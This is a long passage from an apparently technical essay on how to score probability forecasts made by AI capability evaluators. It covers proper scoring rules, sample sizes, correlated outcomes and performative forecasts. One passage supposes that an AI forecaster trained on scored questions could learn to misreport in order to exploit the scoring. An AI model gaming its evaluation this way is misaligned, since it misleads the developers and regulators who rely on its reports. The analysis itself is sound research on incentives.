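Miscalibration is a less serious fault than poor resolution if the evaluator's record is long enough to reveal a consistent bias. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters had given a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. When they had given less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones but exaggerated the chance of rain, and Brier suggested that they adjust their scale. A reader can adjust an evaluator's forecasts in the same way if the bias is known and steady. No such adjustment can fix forecasts with no resolution. An evaluator who gave every model the same 10% might be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which model to hold back.

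Evaluators who give finely graded forecasts, such as 17% and 18%, rarely repeat one, so whoever scores them has to group the forecasts. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm that matches forecasts to observed frequencies and never assigns a lower frequency to a higher forecast. The grouping affects how the score splits into its components but not the total score.

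Ranking evaluators by score can mislead because some questions are inherently more uncertain than others. An evaluator who answers only questions about events with a 5% chance can average 0.0475 by writing "5%" every time, while an excellent forecaster of closely balanced questions might score much worse. Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of questions.

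### Beating a baseline

One way to allow for the difficulty of the questions is a skill score, which compares the forecaster with a simple rule that answered the same ones:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's mean Brier score}}{\text{baseline's mean Brier score}}$$

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, which gives a skill score of about 0.55.

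The long-run frequency is a sensible baseline for rain because one January is much like another, but AI capabilities have mostly gone up. On SWE-Bench Pro, a "no change" forecast would have missed by 57 points within eight months, and anyone who had noticed that models improve could have beaten it. A trend line is a better baseline because it accounts for that improvement and is easy to draw. Pimpale and colleagues' curve was typically off by only 9.5 points. An evaluator with weeks of privileged access to a model should do better than such a curve, and if it doesn't, the access has added nothing to its forecasts.

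A trend line predicts a single number, so turning it into a probability requires a margin of error. Suppose the line puts the next model at 37% on a benchmark, the question is whether the model will score at least 40%, and past errors were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. The chance of reaching 40% is then about 38%.

The choice of baseline can determine whether an evaluator appears skilled. A "no change" rule that gave 0% to all three crossings in the example would score 0.333, and the evaluator's skill relative to it would be a respectable 0.42. A trend line that gave 50% for cybersecurity, 30% for biology and 10% for AI research would score 0.117, and the evaluator's skill relative to it would be −0.66. The organisers should therefore publish the baseline's formula before the forecasts are due, because anyone who chooses the baseline afterwards can make most evaluators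 look good or bad.

For questions about further elicitation, the baseline might be the average gain from earlier elicitation efforts or the forecasts of Chan's control group. A trend across release dates doesn't help with these questions because the model stays the same.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are also generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Take a single question on which the baseline gives 10% and the evaluator believes 30%. If the event does not happen, the baseline's Brier score is only 0.01, and dividing by it greatly magnifies the evaluator's error. If the event happens, the baseline scores 0.81, and dividing by that magnifies the error much less. The evaluator therefore gets the best expected skill score by answering about 0.5% instead of 30%. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of such hedging becomes negligible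 as the number of independent forecasts grows, but evaluators may not have many. Subtracting the scores instead of dividing them avoids the problem, because the evaluator's answers cannot change the baseline's score. In the example, the evaluator did worse than the trend line by about 0.08.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalise giving 30% to something that happens as much as giving 70% to something that doesn't. This seems wrong for dangerous capabilities, because a missed danger may lead to deaths, while a false alarm may delay a useful product. Chan makes this point about underestimating a model, but warns that a regulator who penalises underestimates more heavily may create strong incentives to overestimate.

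Some algebra shows how strong. If the organisers multiply the Brier penalty by $w$ whenever the event happens, an evaluator who believes $q$ does best to state

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

With $w = 5$, a belief of 30% becomes a forecast of 68%, and a belief of 5% becomes 21%. A reader who knew the weight could recover the beliefs, but only by assuming that the evaluator had reported exactly the forecasts that maximized its expected score. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind the predictions as well as the predictions, and looking for consistent overestimation across many prediction evaluations. Both remedies seem useful, though the first relies on the judge's opinion and the second takes time.

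Judging forecasters only after a disaster is an extreme case of the same mistake. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who always forecast far too high. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller over the highest 5% (1.61 against 2.12). The public often judges forecasters this way, and courts sometimes do too. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later.

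Scoring can emphasize serious misses without rewarding exaggeration if the weights are attached to decisions instead of outcomes. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever the evaluator's probability is above some decision threshold $\theta$. Ehm and colleagues assign a penalty of $\theta$ to a false alarm and $1-\theta$ to a miss. A developer that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm therefore has a decision threshold of 5%, because $0.95/0.05 = 19$. If the chance of a crossing is $q$, adding safeguards has an expected penalty of $(1-q)\theta$ and doing nothing has an expected penalty of $q(1-\theta)$. Adding safeguards has the lower expected penalty exactly when $q$ is above $\theta$. An honest forecast therefore leads to the decision with the lower expected penalty, whatever the threshold.

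The organisers can therefore average these costs over many decision thresholds, with any weights they like, and still have a proper score. Schervish, and Ehm and colleagues, show that conversely, subject to technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of this kind. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score has weights proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is why it penalises errors in very small and very large probabilities so heavily.

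People who worry about missed dangers have low decision thresholds, so a score for evaluators could count only low thresholds, for example by weighting those from 0 to 20% equally. An answer of 0% then receives a penalty of 0.90 if the crossing happens, while the penalty for a false alarm is at most 0.10. Exaggerating the risk still doesn't improve an evaluator's expected score. An evaluator who believes the probability is 5% expects a penalty of 0.039 from answering 5%, 0.045 from answering 0%, and 0.095 from answering 21%.

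Under this weighting, the evaluator does better than the trend line, with a mean loss of 0.035 against 0.042, although the trend line had a much better Brier score. The trend line's Brier advantage came from giving the cybersecurity crossing a 50% probability when the evaluator gave it 30%, but a developer that acts at 20% or below would have added safeguards under either forecast. For AI research, the evaluator gave 5% and the trend line 10%, and the lower forecast would have spared some of these developers a false alarm.

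Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer. Guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before doctors recommend a preventive drug, with suggested thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Of four statistical models, one had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best score over that range of thresholds.

Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each evaluator's average loss at every threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one evaluator's curve is never above another's, no proper score will rank that evaluator lower. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how the score weights the thresholds, and developers and regulators can look up the thresholds that match their own view of how harmful each kind of error is.

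The same method works for benchmark numbers. The CRPS stays proper when its cut-offs are weighted, for instance by counting only those above 40 tasks. When Lerch and colleagues applied a weighted CRPS of this kind to their simulation, the extremist lost by 0.575 to 0.018.

A scoring rule that counts only thresholds up to 20% scores forecasts of 30% and 90% identically, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Giving the remaining thresholds a small weight makes it strictly proper. Weighting may also make it harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones, which matters when resolved questions are scarce. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary logarithmic score detected the better forecaster more reliably than weighted scores did. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighted scores can be useful when only one region is of interest, for example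 because a forecaster does well there and poorly elsewhere.

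## How many resolved forecasts it takes to tell evaluators apart

A good evaluator can easily score worse than a mediocre one by luck, because each question has only one outcome, which shows whether an event happened but not whether it had a 70% chance of happening. For this reason, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) calls forecasting "especially sample-hungry".

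MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how much luck matters in a simple case where every event has a 50% chance of happening, one forecaster knows this, and another is always off by ten percentage points. The second forecaster still has about a 16% chance of getting the better Brier score over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

### Rare events and common ones

Rare events need far more questions. Take events with a true chance of 1%, and suppose that evaluator A says 1% every time while evaluator B says 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, B's penalty is larger by $\ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303$ when the event happens. When it doesn't, A's penalty is larger by $\ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.009$. A's expected advantage per question is therefore

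$$0.01 \times 2.303 - 0.99 \times 0.009 = 0.0141,$$

and its standard deviation is

$$(2.303 + 0.009)\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} = 0.23.$$

The noise on a single question is about 16 times as large as the advantage. Averaging over $n$ independent questions leaves the expected advantage unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to $0.23/\sqrt{n}$, which is the standard error. The advantage equals two standard errors when

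$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.23}{0.0141}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}070.$$

An evaluator that answered 40 such questions a year would need about 27 years. There is a 37% chance that no event happens in the first 100 questions, in which case B would have the better score.

With 1,070 questions, A would almost certainly be ahead, but its lead would be larger than two standard errors only about half the time, because luck reduces the lead as often as it increases it. Organisers who want an 80% chance of seeing a lead that large need about 2,100 questions.

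The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. A always states the true chance, and the last two columns show how many independent questions it takes for the expected gap to equal two standard errors.

| True chance (A's forecast) | B's forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,070 | 1,960 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 210 | 380 |
| 30% | 3% | 27 | 46 |
| 30% | 10% | 65 | 84 |
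| 30% | 20% | 310 | 340 |

B is wrong by a factor of ten in each of the first three rows, but under the logarithmic score, detecting the error takes 40 times as many questions at 1% as at 30%. Smaller errors are hard to detect even near 30%.

The logarithmic score needs fewer questions in every row. Lerch and colleagues connect its advantage to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one is right uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The difference between their logarithmic scores is the logarithm of that ratio.

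In practice, no evaluator is exactly right and nobody knows the true chances, but MacKay gives a bound that requires only the forecasts. If two evaluators' forecasts have a root-mean-square difference of $\delta$, the gap between their mean Brier scores over $n$ questions has a standard deviation of at most $\delta/\sqrt{n}$. For forecasts that differ by ten points, the bound over 100 questions is 0.01, so a gap should exceed 0.02, or twice the bound, before anyone takes it seriously. MacKay once won a departmental forecasting tournament on 64 World Cup matches by 0.002, which he attributes to luck. In the earlier example of three threshold crossings, the evaluator scored 0.08 worse than the trend line, but the bound is 0.07, so the result is weak evidence against the evaluator.

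AI forecasters can produce much longer records. Bosse and colleagues had several models forecast 1,499 automatically generated questions about world events, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 against GPT-5's 0.149. Even if the two models' forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points, the gap between their scores would be almost three standard deviations. But this assumes the questions were independent, and 121 of them were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza.

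### When the questions share a cause

The outcomes of questions about AI capabilities also share a cause, the general pace of progress. A better training method could make a developer's next model better than expected at cybersecurity, biology and software engineering at once, and forecasters did underestimate several measures together in 2025 and 2026. An evaluator who expected fast progress would then be right about many questions for a single reason.

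Suppose that every pair of outcomes has a correlation of $r$, and that A gives a higher probability than B on every question by about the same amount. The differences between their scores then have the same correlation. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference on one question, the average over $n$ questions has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big),$$

so the $n$ questions carry only as much information as

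$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 40 questions are worth about three. Adding more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed $1/r$, or 3.3. The true correlation is uncertain, but even at 0.05, 40 questions are worth only 14.

Ranking forecasters also rewards gambling when the outcomes of many questions share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who forecast the politics of 2025 before the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster who assumed one winner would do worse on average than an honest one who averaged over both possible winners, but would have a much better chance of coming first.

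The same thing can happen with AI progress. Suppose the coming year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each capability question has an 80% chance of "yes" in a fast year and 20% in a slow one. The correlation between outcomes is then 0.36. An honest evaluator who can't tell which year is coming answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler who answers 80% to every question expects 0.16 in a fast year and 0.52 in a slow one. The gambler's average of 0.34 is worse, yet with a long list of questions the gambler beats the honest evaluator in about half of all years.

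Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Both the forecasting dates and the resolution dates have to change, so that one unknown doesn't affect every period. In the example, if the years are independent, the gambler would come out ahead over ten years only about 5% of the time. Testing this way takes longer. Distinguishing 30% from 3% took 27 independent questions, but with a correlation of 0.3 between questions in the same round, it takes nine separate rounds of 40 questions each.

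A quicker remedy is to choose questions on which the evaluators disagree in both directions. If A gives higher probabilities than B on half the questions and lower ones on the other half, an unexpectedly fast year helps A on some questions and hurts it on others, so most of the shared luck cancels out. When the disagreements are all about equally large, 40 questions with a correlation of 0.3 are as informative as 57 independent ones. Questions about which tasks a model will fail, or which of two benchmarks its successor will improve on more, are therefore better than a list of questions that are all about whether progress will be fast.

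### Records that mislead

Forecasters who expect nothing to happen tend to look good for a long time. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a world in which a pandemic or other large catastrophe has a 2% chance of occurring. If that is the chance per year, the average wait is 50 years, and until the catastrophe arrives, people who say 2% have a worse record than people who say roughly 0%. Compared with a forecaster who says 0%, one who says 2% has a Brier score that is 0.0004 worse in each quiet year and 0.0396 better in the year of the catastrophe, which makes up for 99 quiet years. But there is a 67% chance that the first 20 years are all quiet, and anyone who chose advisers by their scores during that time would favour those who dismissed the risk.

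A "no change" forecast does badly on benchmark scores because they keep rising, so the problem mainly concerns questions about abrupt events, such as a serious incident or the theft of a model's weights. An evaluator could build a long, nearly perfect record by forecasting 0.1% for every such question. That record would confirm the already known fact that these events are uncommon, but it would give little evidence about whether 0.1% was a better forecast than 1%.

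After a disaster, people tend to make the opposite mistake and favour forecasters who exaggerate, like the extremist in Lerch and colleagues' simulation. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. It also affects yes-or-no forecasts.

For example, suppose each of 100 models has a 5% chance of being involved in a serious incident, and five of them are. One evaluator forecasts 5% for every model, and an alarmist forecasts 90%. On the five incidents alone, the alarmist's mean Brier score is 0.01 and the other evaluator's is 0.90. Over all 100 models, the alarmist scores 0.77 and the other evaluator 0.05.

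A proper scoring rule stops being proper once someone discards cases according to how they turned out, so it gives no protection here. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that even sorting forecasts into groups by outcome biases the evaluation. It is safe to group them by the probability the forecaster gave. If someone collects every case in which the alarmist said 90% and finds that 5% led to an incident, the exaggeration is obvious.

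The dilemma is less serious when events are easy to predict, as Lerch and colleagues found by varying the noise in a simulation. A skilled forecaster will then have given high probabilities to most of the events that happened, so an exaggerator gains little. Incidents involving AI are probably not that predictable. Investigators will want to ask what evaluators had said before an incident, but they should also look at the same evaluators' forecasts for models that caused no trouble.

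Judging everyone on the same complete set of questions still doesn't guarantee that the best forecaster wins. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 300 forecasters and 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The forecasters' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

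The most accurate forecasters gave nearly the same answers, so they got nearly the same score. Forecasters with errors of around ten points did worse on average, but there were many of them and their errors varied, so a few erred by chance towards what happened on most questions and could win. When Aldous made even the best forecasters inaccurate by five or ten points, the better forecasters won more often, though less often than one might guess.

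There are far fewer than 300 evaluators, but even a handful of rivals can often keep the best one from winning. Aldous calculates that if every event has a 50% chance, a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points in a random direction has about a 15% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions. A perfect evaluator with nine such rivals would therefore win only about a quarter of the time. Aldous assumes that forecasters' errors are independent, which he admits is unrealistic because people who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Evaluators with similar errors would have fewer chances to overtake the best one by luck, but we would still need to check whether chance could explain the winner's margin.

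Comparing two forecasters is more reliable than picking the best one from a field. In Aldous's simulations, a forecaster whose typical error was five points smaller than a given opponent's beat that opponent about 75% of the time, and one whose error was ten points smaller won about 90% of the time. A developer choosing between two evaluators can learn something from 100 questions, especially if it considers the gap between their scores as well as their ranking.

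### Getting more from the same record

The table suggests asking mostly about events with probabilities near the middle. Organisers can look for these by making a rough forecast first and discarding questions that seem almost certain either way. They should base this selection only on information that the evaluators also have. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models on forecasts about simulated worlds, warns that if organisers pick cases so that the true probabilities are evenly spread, a forecaster who doesn't know about the selection can lose to someone who always answers 50%.

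Good performance on these questions may not extend to rare events, and an average Brier score can hide the difference. Paleka and colleagues consider a set in which half the questions are coin-flips and half concern events with a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin-flips scores about 0.125. One with no insight into the rare events but moderately good insight into the coin-flips scores about 0.10 and ranks higher. Organisers should therefore report the two groups separately, even though the score for rare events will be very noisy.

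Running each task several times can remove some of the luck. A model may solve a task on one run and fail on the next, so an evaluator could forecast the fraction of 20 runs that will succeed. Suppose the true success rate is 30%, and one evaluator forecasts 30% while another forecasts 20%. Running 17 tasks 20 times each distinguishes the two evaluators about as well as running 340 tasks once each. Repetition doesn't help with tasks that the model always solves or always fails, or with uncertainty about how capable the next model will be.

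Pooling an evaluator's forecasts across models and developers gives more forecasts to score, and pooling across years also covers several periods of progress. Forty questions about four models released in the same month are less useful than 40 about models released over three years. Pooling assumes that the evaluator's skill stays roughly constant, which is doubtful if its staff or its access to models has changed.

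Shrinkage corrects for the tendency of the leader in a short contest to have been lucky. It moves each evaluator's score towards the group average, and moves it further when the score is noisier. If true skill varies between evaluators with variance $\tau^2$ and luck adds variance $s^2$, the best estimate keeps only a fraction

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

of an evaluator's lead. For example, suppose that evaluators' long-run Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, and that one of them is 0.03 better than average over 40 questions. If its forecasts typically differ from the group's by ten points, MacKay's bound puts the luck at up to 0.016 for independent questions, and the estimated lead shrinks to about 0.009. If the questions are worth only three independent ones, it shrinks to about 0.001. The organisers have to estimate how much skill varies, which is itself hard with few evaluators,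 but reporting the raw lead amounts to assuming that luck played no part.

Long records contain information about skill. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) studied the Good Judgment Project, a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. Among 130 active forecasters, Brier scores from the first three years explained 37% of the variation in fourth-year scores. Each forecaster had answered well over 100 questions, a number few evaluators could reach soon.

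While waiting for questions to resolve, organisers could test the forecasters' reasoning and numeracy. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that chooses the most informative tests for each person, based on their results so far. The scores were closely related to forecasting accuracy in a separate group of people. However, the first group came from Facebook, and such tests would probably separate professional evaluators less well, since most are good at this kind of reasoning.

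Another difficulty is that evaluators will often answer different questions, because they have access to different models. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, can handle this. They estimate each forecaster's skill together with each question's difficulty and discrimination (how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones). Bo and colleagues' version estimates skill from a weighted sum of Brier scores, giving more weight to questions that discriminate well. These skill estimates predicted fourth-year accuracy slightly better than the plain scores did, explaining 39% of the variation. In simulations with 80% of the answers missing, they still correlated at 0.85 or higher with the forecasters' true skill.

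Bo and colleagues had forecasts from at least 69 people on every question in their main dataset. A handful of evaluators would not provide enough data to estimate so many quantities, but outside forecasters, such as Chan's control group, could provide the missing data by answering the same questions.

The weights also raise a problem for safety, because an evaluator who foresaw a surprise that almost everyone else missed could get little credit for it. The model poorly fitted 13 of the 32 events that broke with the status quo, compared with 7 of the 120 that didn't, and the poorly fitted events had low discrimination on average. Giving little credit may be reasonable if the success was luck, but it could also hide the skill that a developer most needs. Organisers who use such a model should therefore publish the unweighted scores too.

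## When the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose an evaluator gives a 60% chance that criminals will use a new model in a serious cyberattack within three months of its release. A developer that takes this seriously will strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or cancel it. If the model still comes out, the developer's response has made an attack less likely, so the forecast will probably score worse than if the developer had ignored it. If the developer cancels the release, the question becomes void and the forecast can't be scored.

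A forecast is performative if it changes the probability of the event it is about. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to introduce social distancing, which prevents many of the cases. Other forecasts help bring about what they predict. If a newspaper reports that a bank run is likely, its readers may withdraw their money.

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. For a report $r$ and a true chance $q$, the expected penalty is $(r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. If $q$ depends on $r$, the second term is no longer fixed, and the score also rewards the evaluator for reducing that term by pushing $q$ towards 0 or 1, where outcomes are easier to predict.

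### A small case

Let $p$ be the chance of a bad finding if the evaluator reports 0%, and suppose that each percentage point of reported risk prompts precautions that lower the chance by $a$ points:

$$q = p - ar.$$

A report is self-consistent if it equals the chance that it leads to. Setting $r = p - ar$ gives $r = p/(1+a)$, which is 25% when $p = 0.3$ and $a = 0.2$. To find the report with the best expected score, substitute $p - ar$ for $q$ in the expected penalty, which becomes

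$$(1+2a)r^2 - (2p+a)r + p.$$

This is lowest at

$$r = \frac{2p+a}{2+4a},$$

or 28.6% with the same numbers. The extra alarm lowers the chance to 24.3%, so the evaluator overstates the risk by about four percentage points. The overstatement costs some accuracy, but it also makes the bad finding rarer and therefore easier to predict.

The distortion reverses when the danger is likely. With $p = 0.9$, the self-consistent report is 75%, but the report with the best expected score is 71.4%, because a milder warning leads to fewer precautions and makes the bad finding more certain. This case is more worrying because the evaluator plays down a danger that will probably occur.

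The incentive to depart from the self-consistent report is weak, though. In both examples, the best report lowers the expected penalty by less than 0.002, which is much smaller than the effect of luck in any realistic record. Human evaluators might never notice the advantage, but an AI forecaster trained on many thousands of scored questions could learn to exploit it.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies forecasts that move the chance of an event towards the forecast, from $p$ to $\alpha r + (1-\alpha)p$, where $r$ is the reported probability. This might happen with a question about jailbreaks, if a high forecast encourages more people to try. An evaluator can be honest, since reporting $p$ leaves the chance at $p$, but one who believes the chance is below one half does best to report a lower number. With $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the best report is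 23.3%, and the chance ends up at 28.7%. In another of Chan's models, confident forecasts push the chance back towards 50%, and the best report is distorted in the opposite direction. Readers who don't know how people will react to a forecast therefore can't tell in which direction to correct it.

### Keeping the distortion small

Misreporting helps an evaluator only up to a limit. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast's influence as the most the event's chance can move for each point of change in the report. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting chance is at most the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the first example this limit is 0.2 × 21.4, or 4.3 points, which equals the actual gap. With an influence of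 0.1, the gap could not exceed five points, because a report can be at most 50 points from 50%.

A regulator can reduce each evaluator's influence by averaging several reports and responding only to the average. With five evaluators in the first example, each has an influence of 0.04, and the overstatement shrinks from about four points to one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets in which each trader has little influence. Averaging is simple, but it requires several evaluators with access to the same model.

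A different scoring rule can also help. For yes-or-no questions, if the organisers know a limit on the influence, they can choose a proper score that makes the gap as small as they like, but the score will penalise misreports very unevenly. Holding the gap to one point when the influence is 0.2 can mean penalising a small misreport near 67% about 28 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%, and one near 50% 3,000 times as heavily as one near 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every score with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks. They also prove that with three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small. A question that can end in "yes", "no" or "void" arguably already has three outcomes, so this method would be of little use to a laboratory.

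When an event can happen many times, the organisers can remove the reward for predictability directly. Suppose that a model succeeds in a fraction $f$ of $n$ runs at a task. Boeken and colleagues show that the penalty

$$(f-r)^2 - \frac{f(1-f)}{n-1}$$

equals $(r-q)^2$ on average, so the evaluator does best with the self-consistent report. This would work for a forecast of how often a model will succeed in 20 runs, but a model crosses a capability threshold only once.

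Chan's own remedy is for the client to pay the evaluator a fixed fee, whatever its score, and penalise it if an audit finds that it misreported. A regulator could run such an audit by comparing published forecasts with the evaluator's internal documents. This would catch an organisation that wrote down one number and published another. It would be less effective against staff who had convinced themselves that the convenient number was right, and Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the truth.

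### Thresholds and void questions

Many safety policies make developers respond abruptly, which is harder to deal with. Suppose that a developer delays a release whenever the evaluator reports at least a 20% chance of a bad outcome, and that the delay cuts the chance from 25% to 2%. No report is then self-consistent, because the chance is 25% if the evaluator reports less than 20%, and 2% if it reports 20% or more.

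The evaluator does best to report exactly 20%, which has an expected penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.19 for anything just below. Over many such cases, events it gave 20% would happen 2% of the time. A reader who didn't know about the delays would call the evaluator an alarmist, although its warnings had worked. The scoring also rewards real alarmism. If the chance without a delay were only 10%, an honest report would be self-consistent, but its expected penalty would be 0.09, so the evaluator would still do better to report 20%.

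Organisers also have to decide how to score a question that becomes void. Suppose the question is whether a serious incident will follow a model's release, and the developer cancels the release if the evaluator reports 20% or more. An evaluator who believes the chance is 30% if the release goes ahead would void the question by reporting that honestly. If void questions receive a penalty of zero, an evaluator can get a perfect score by reporting at least 20% for every model, so that none is released.

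Subtracting a baseline's score avoids the hedging problem with skill scores, but it makes steering worse because a void question counts as a tie with the baseline. Suppose the baseline says 10%. An evaluator who honestly reports 30% scores zero because the developer cancels the release. If the evaluator reports 19% instead, the developer goes ahead, and the evaluator expects to beat the baseline by 0.028. The scoring system would reward the evaluator for helping to release a model that the evaluator considers too dangerous. Leaving void questions out of the average also encourages steering, because an evaluator can raise its expected average by causing questions to be voided when it expects to score worse than usual on them.

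### One forecast for each decision

Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each possible decision. Climate scientists do this when they predict temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. An evaluator could forecast the chance of an incident if the developer releases a model with one package of safeguards, and the chance if it releases the model with another. Whichever package the developer chooses, the evaluator will have made a forecast for it with a definite target.

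Conditional forecasts work if the forecast affects the event only through the decision, so the conditions have to be specific. If the condition is just "release", a pessimistic forecast can still lead the laboratory to change its safeguards, and so change the outcome. Forecasts that reach attackers might also change their behaviour directly. Still, any laboratory could start asking for conditional forecasts now, and it would learn more about its options from them than from a single number.

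However, they don't make honesty the evaluator's best strategy. Othman and Sandholm showed why in 2010 with an example, recast here as a choice of safeguards. The developer will pick whichever package the evaluator rates more likely to withstand attackers for 60 days, and the evaluator believes the chances are 50% for package A and 25% for package B. If the evaluator reports those numbers, the developer picks A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the evaluator gives A only 20%, the developer picks B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody tests the false forecast about A, so the evaluator's record would look perfectly calibrated even though the developer would have the weaker safeguards.

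Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats good and bad outcomes alike can rule this out if the developer always picks the option that looks best. They did find a score that treats them differently and works when there are only two possible outcomes. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives a form of it that amounts to the ordinary Brier score plus one point whenever the outcome is good. An honest evaluator then expects 0.25 points if the developer picks A and 0.06 if it picks B, so it has no reason to steer the developer towards B.

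A regulator could use this to choose between two sets of safeguards. It would fail for deciding whether to release a model, because withholding every model is the surest way to earn a bonus for "no incident". The bonus has to reflect the benefits of a release as well as the harms. Oesterheld and Conitzer work out the general requirements in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The client must give or sell the expert something like shares in the client's utility, which is a single number for how well everything turned out, and no expert may profit when things go badly.

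This is a poor fit for scoring evaluators. The regulator would have to put figures on every benefit and harm, then wait for harms that seldom occur. If the developer is the client, the evaluator gains a financial stake in the company it is supposed to judge. The purpose of scoring evaluators is to create a public record of probabilities, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that their scheme can reward honesty only about which decision is best and how much utility to expect from it, not about the probability of a particular outcome.

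Boeken and colleagues recover some of this by adding a small ordinary score to the share of utility. The score must be too small to make a worse decision attractive, so the organisers have to know the smallest difference in expected utility between any two options. In a close decision, where an accurate forecast would be most valuable, the score must be close to zero.

### Lotteries and rivals

Chen and Kash found another solution. They showed that a strictly proper score exists if the decision-maker chooses at random and gives every option some chance. The organisers divide the evaluator's score by the probability of the option that was chosen. Suppose a developer picks the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. The developer multiplies the score by about 1.01 after picking the better-looking option and by 100 after picking the other. On average, each conditional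 forecast then counts as much as it would if the developer always picked that option.

A laboratory could use a lottery to choose between two acceptable monitoring systems, but it could not credibly promise a 1% chance of releasing a model that it expects to help kill thousands of people. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) raises the same objection to lotteries over very bad options. Also, if the score for an option with a 1% chance were multiplied by 100 to compensate, that one score would outweigh the rest of a 40-question record.

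A milder lottery would apply to the forecasts instead of the decisions. The organisers could seal a random tenth of the forecasts until the outcomes are known, and score only those. Evaluators who don't know which forecasts will stay sealed do best by always stating the chance of the event if nobody reacts to the forecast. A developer also needs to know that chance before deciding how to react. But the developer would make a tenth of its decisions without the evaluator's probability, which is tolerable only when little is at stake or other evaluators would warn of the danger. Resolved questions are also already scarce, and this scheme would score only a tenth of them.

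Hudson proposes making evaluators compete. Each evaluator's score is its own proper score minus the average of the others', so the scores always sum to zero. An evaluator no longer gains by steering the developer towards an easy question, because its rivals' scores improve by the same amount. In the two-package example, suppose one evaluator gives A 20%, its rival honestly gives A 50%, and the developer uses the more favourable forecast for each option. The developer then picks A, and the dishonest evaluator's expected score is −0.09.

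Regulators may dislike a rule that always uses the more optimistic forecast. With two evaluators, the developer can use the average of their forecasts instead. Hudson proves that the developer still chooses the best option in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which neither evaluator could gain by changing its own forecasts while the other's stay the same.

Of the repairs for conditional forecasts, this one is closest to existing practice, since several organisations already test the same models. But Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same things, and real evaluators have different access and expertise. An evaluator that knows more about package B than its rival does expects to outscore that rival if the developer chooses B, so it still has a reason to steer the developer towards B. In Hudson's simulations, AI forecasters trained on the competitive score stayed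 accurate even when their predictions differed somewhat, but this was in a toy environment with eight possible decisions and eight outcomes. Evaluators could also collude, especially since there are so few of them.

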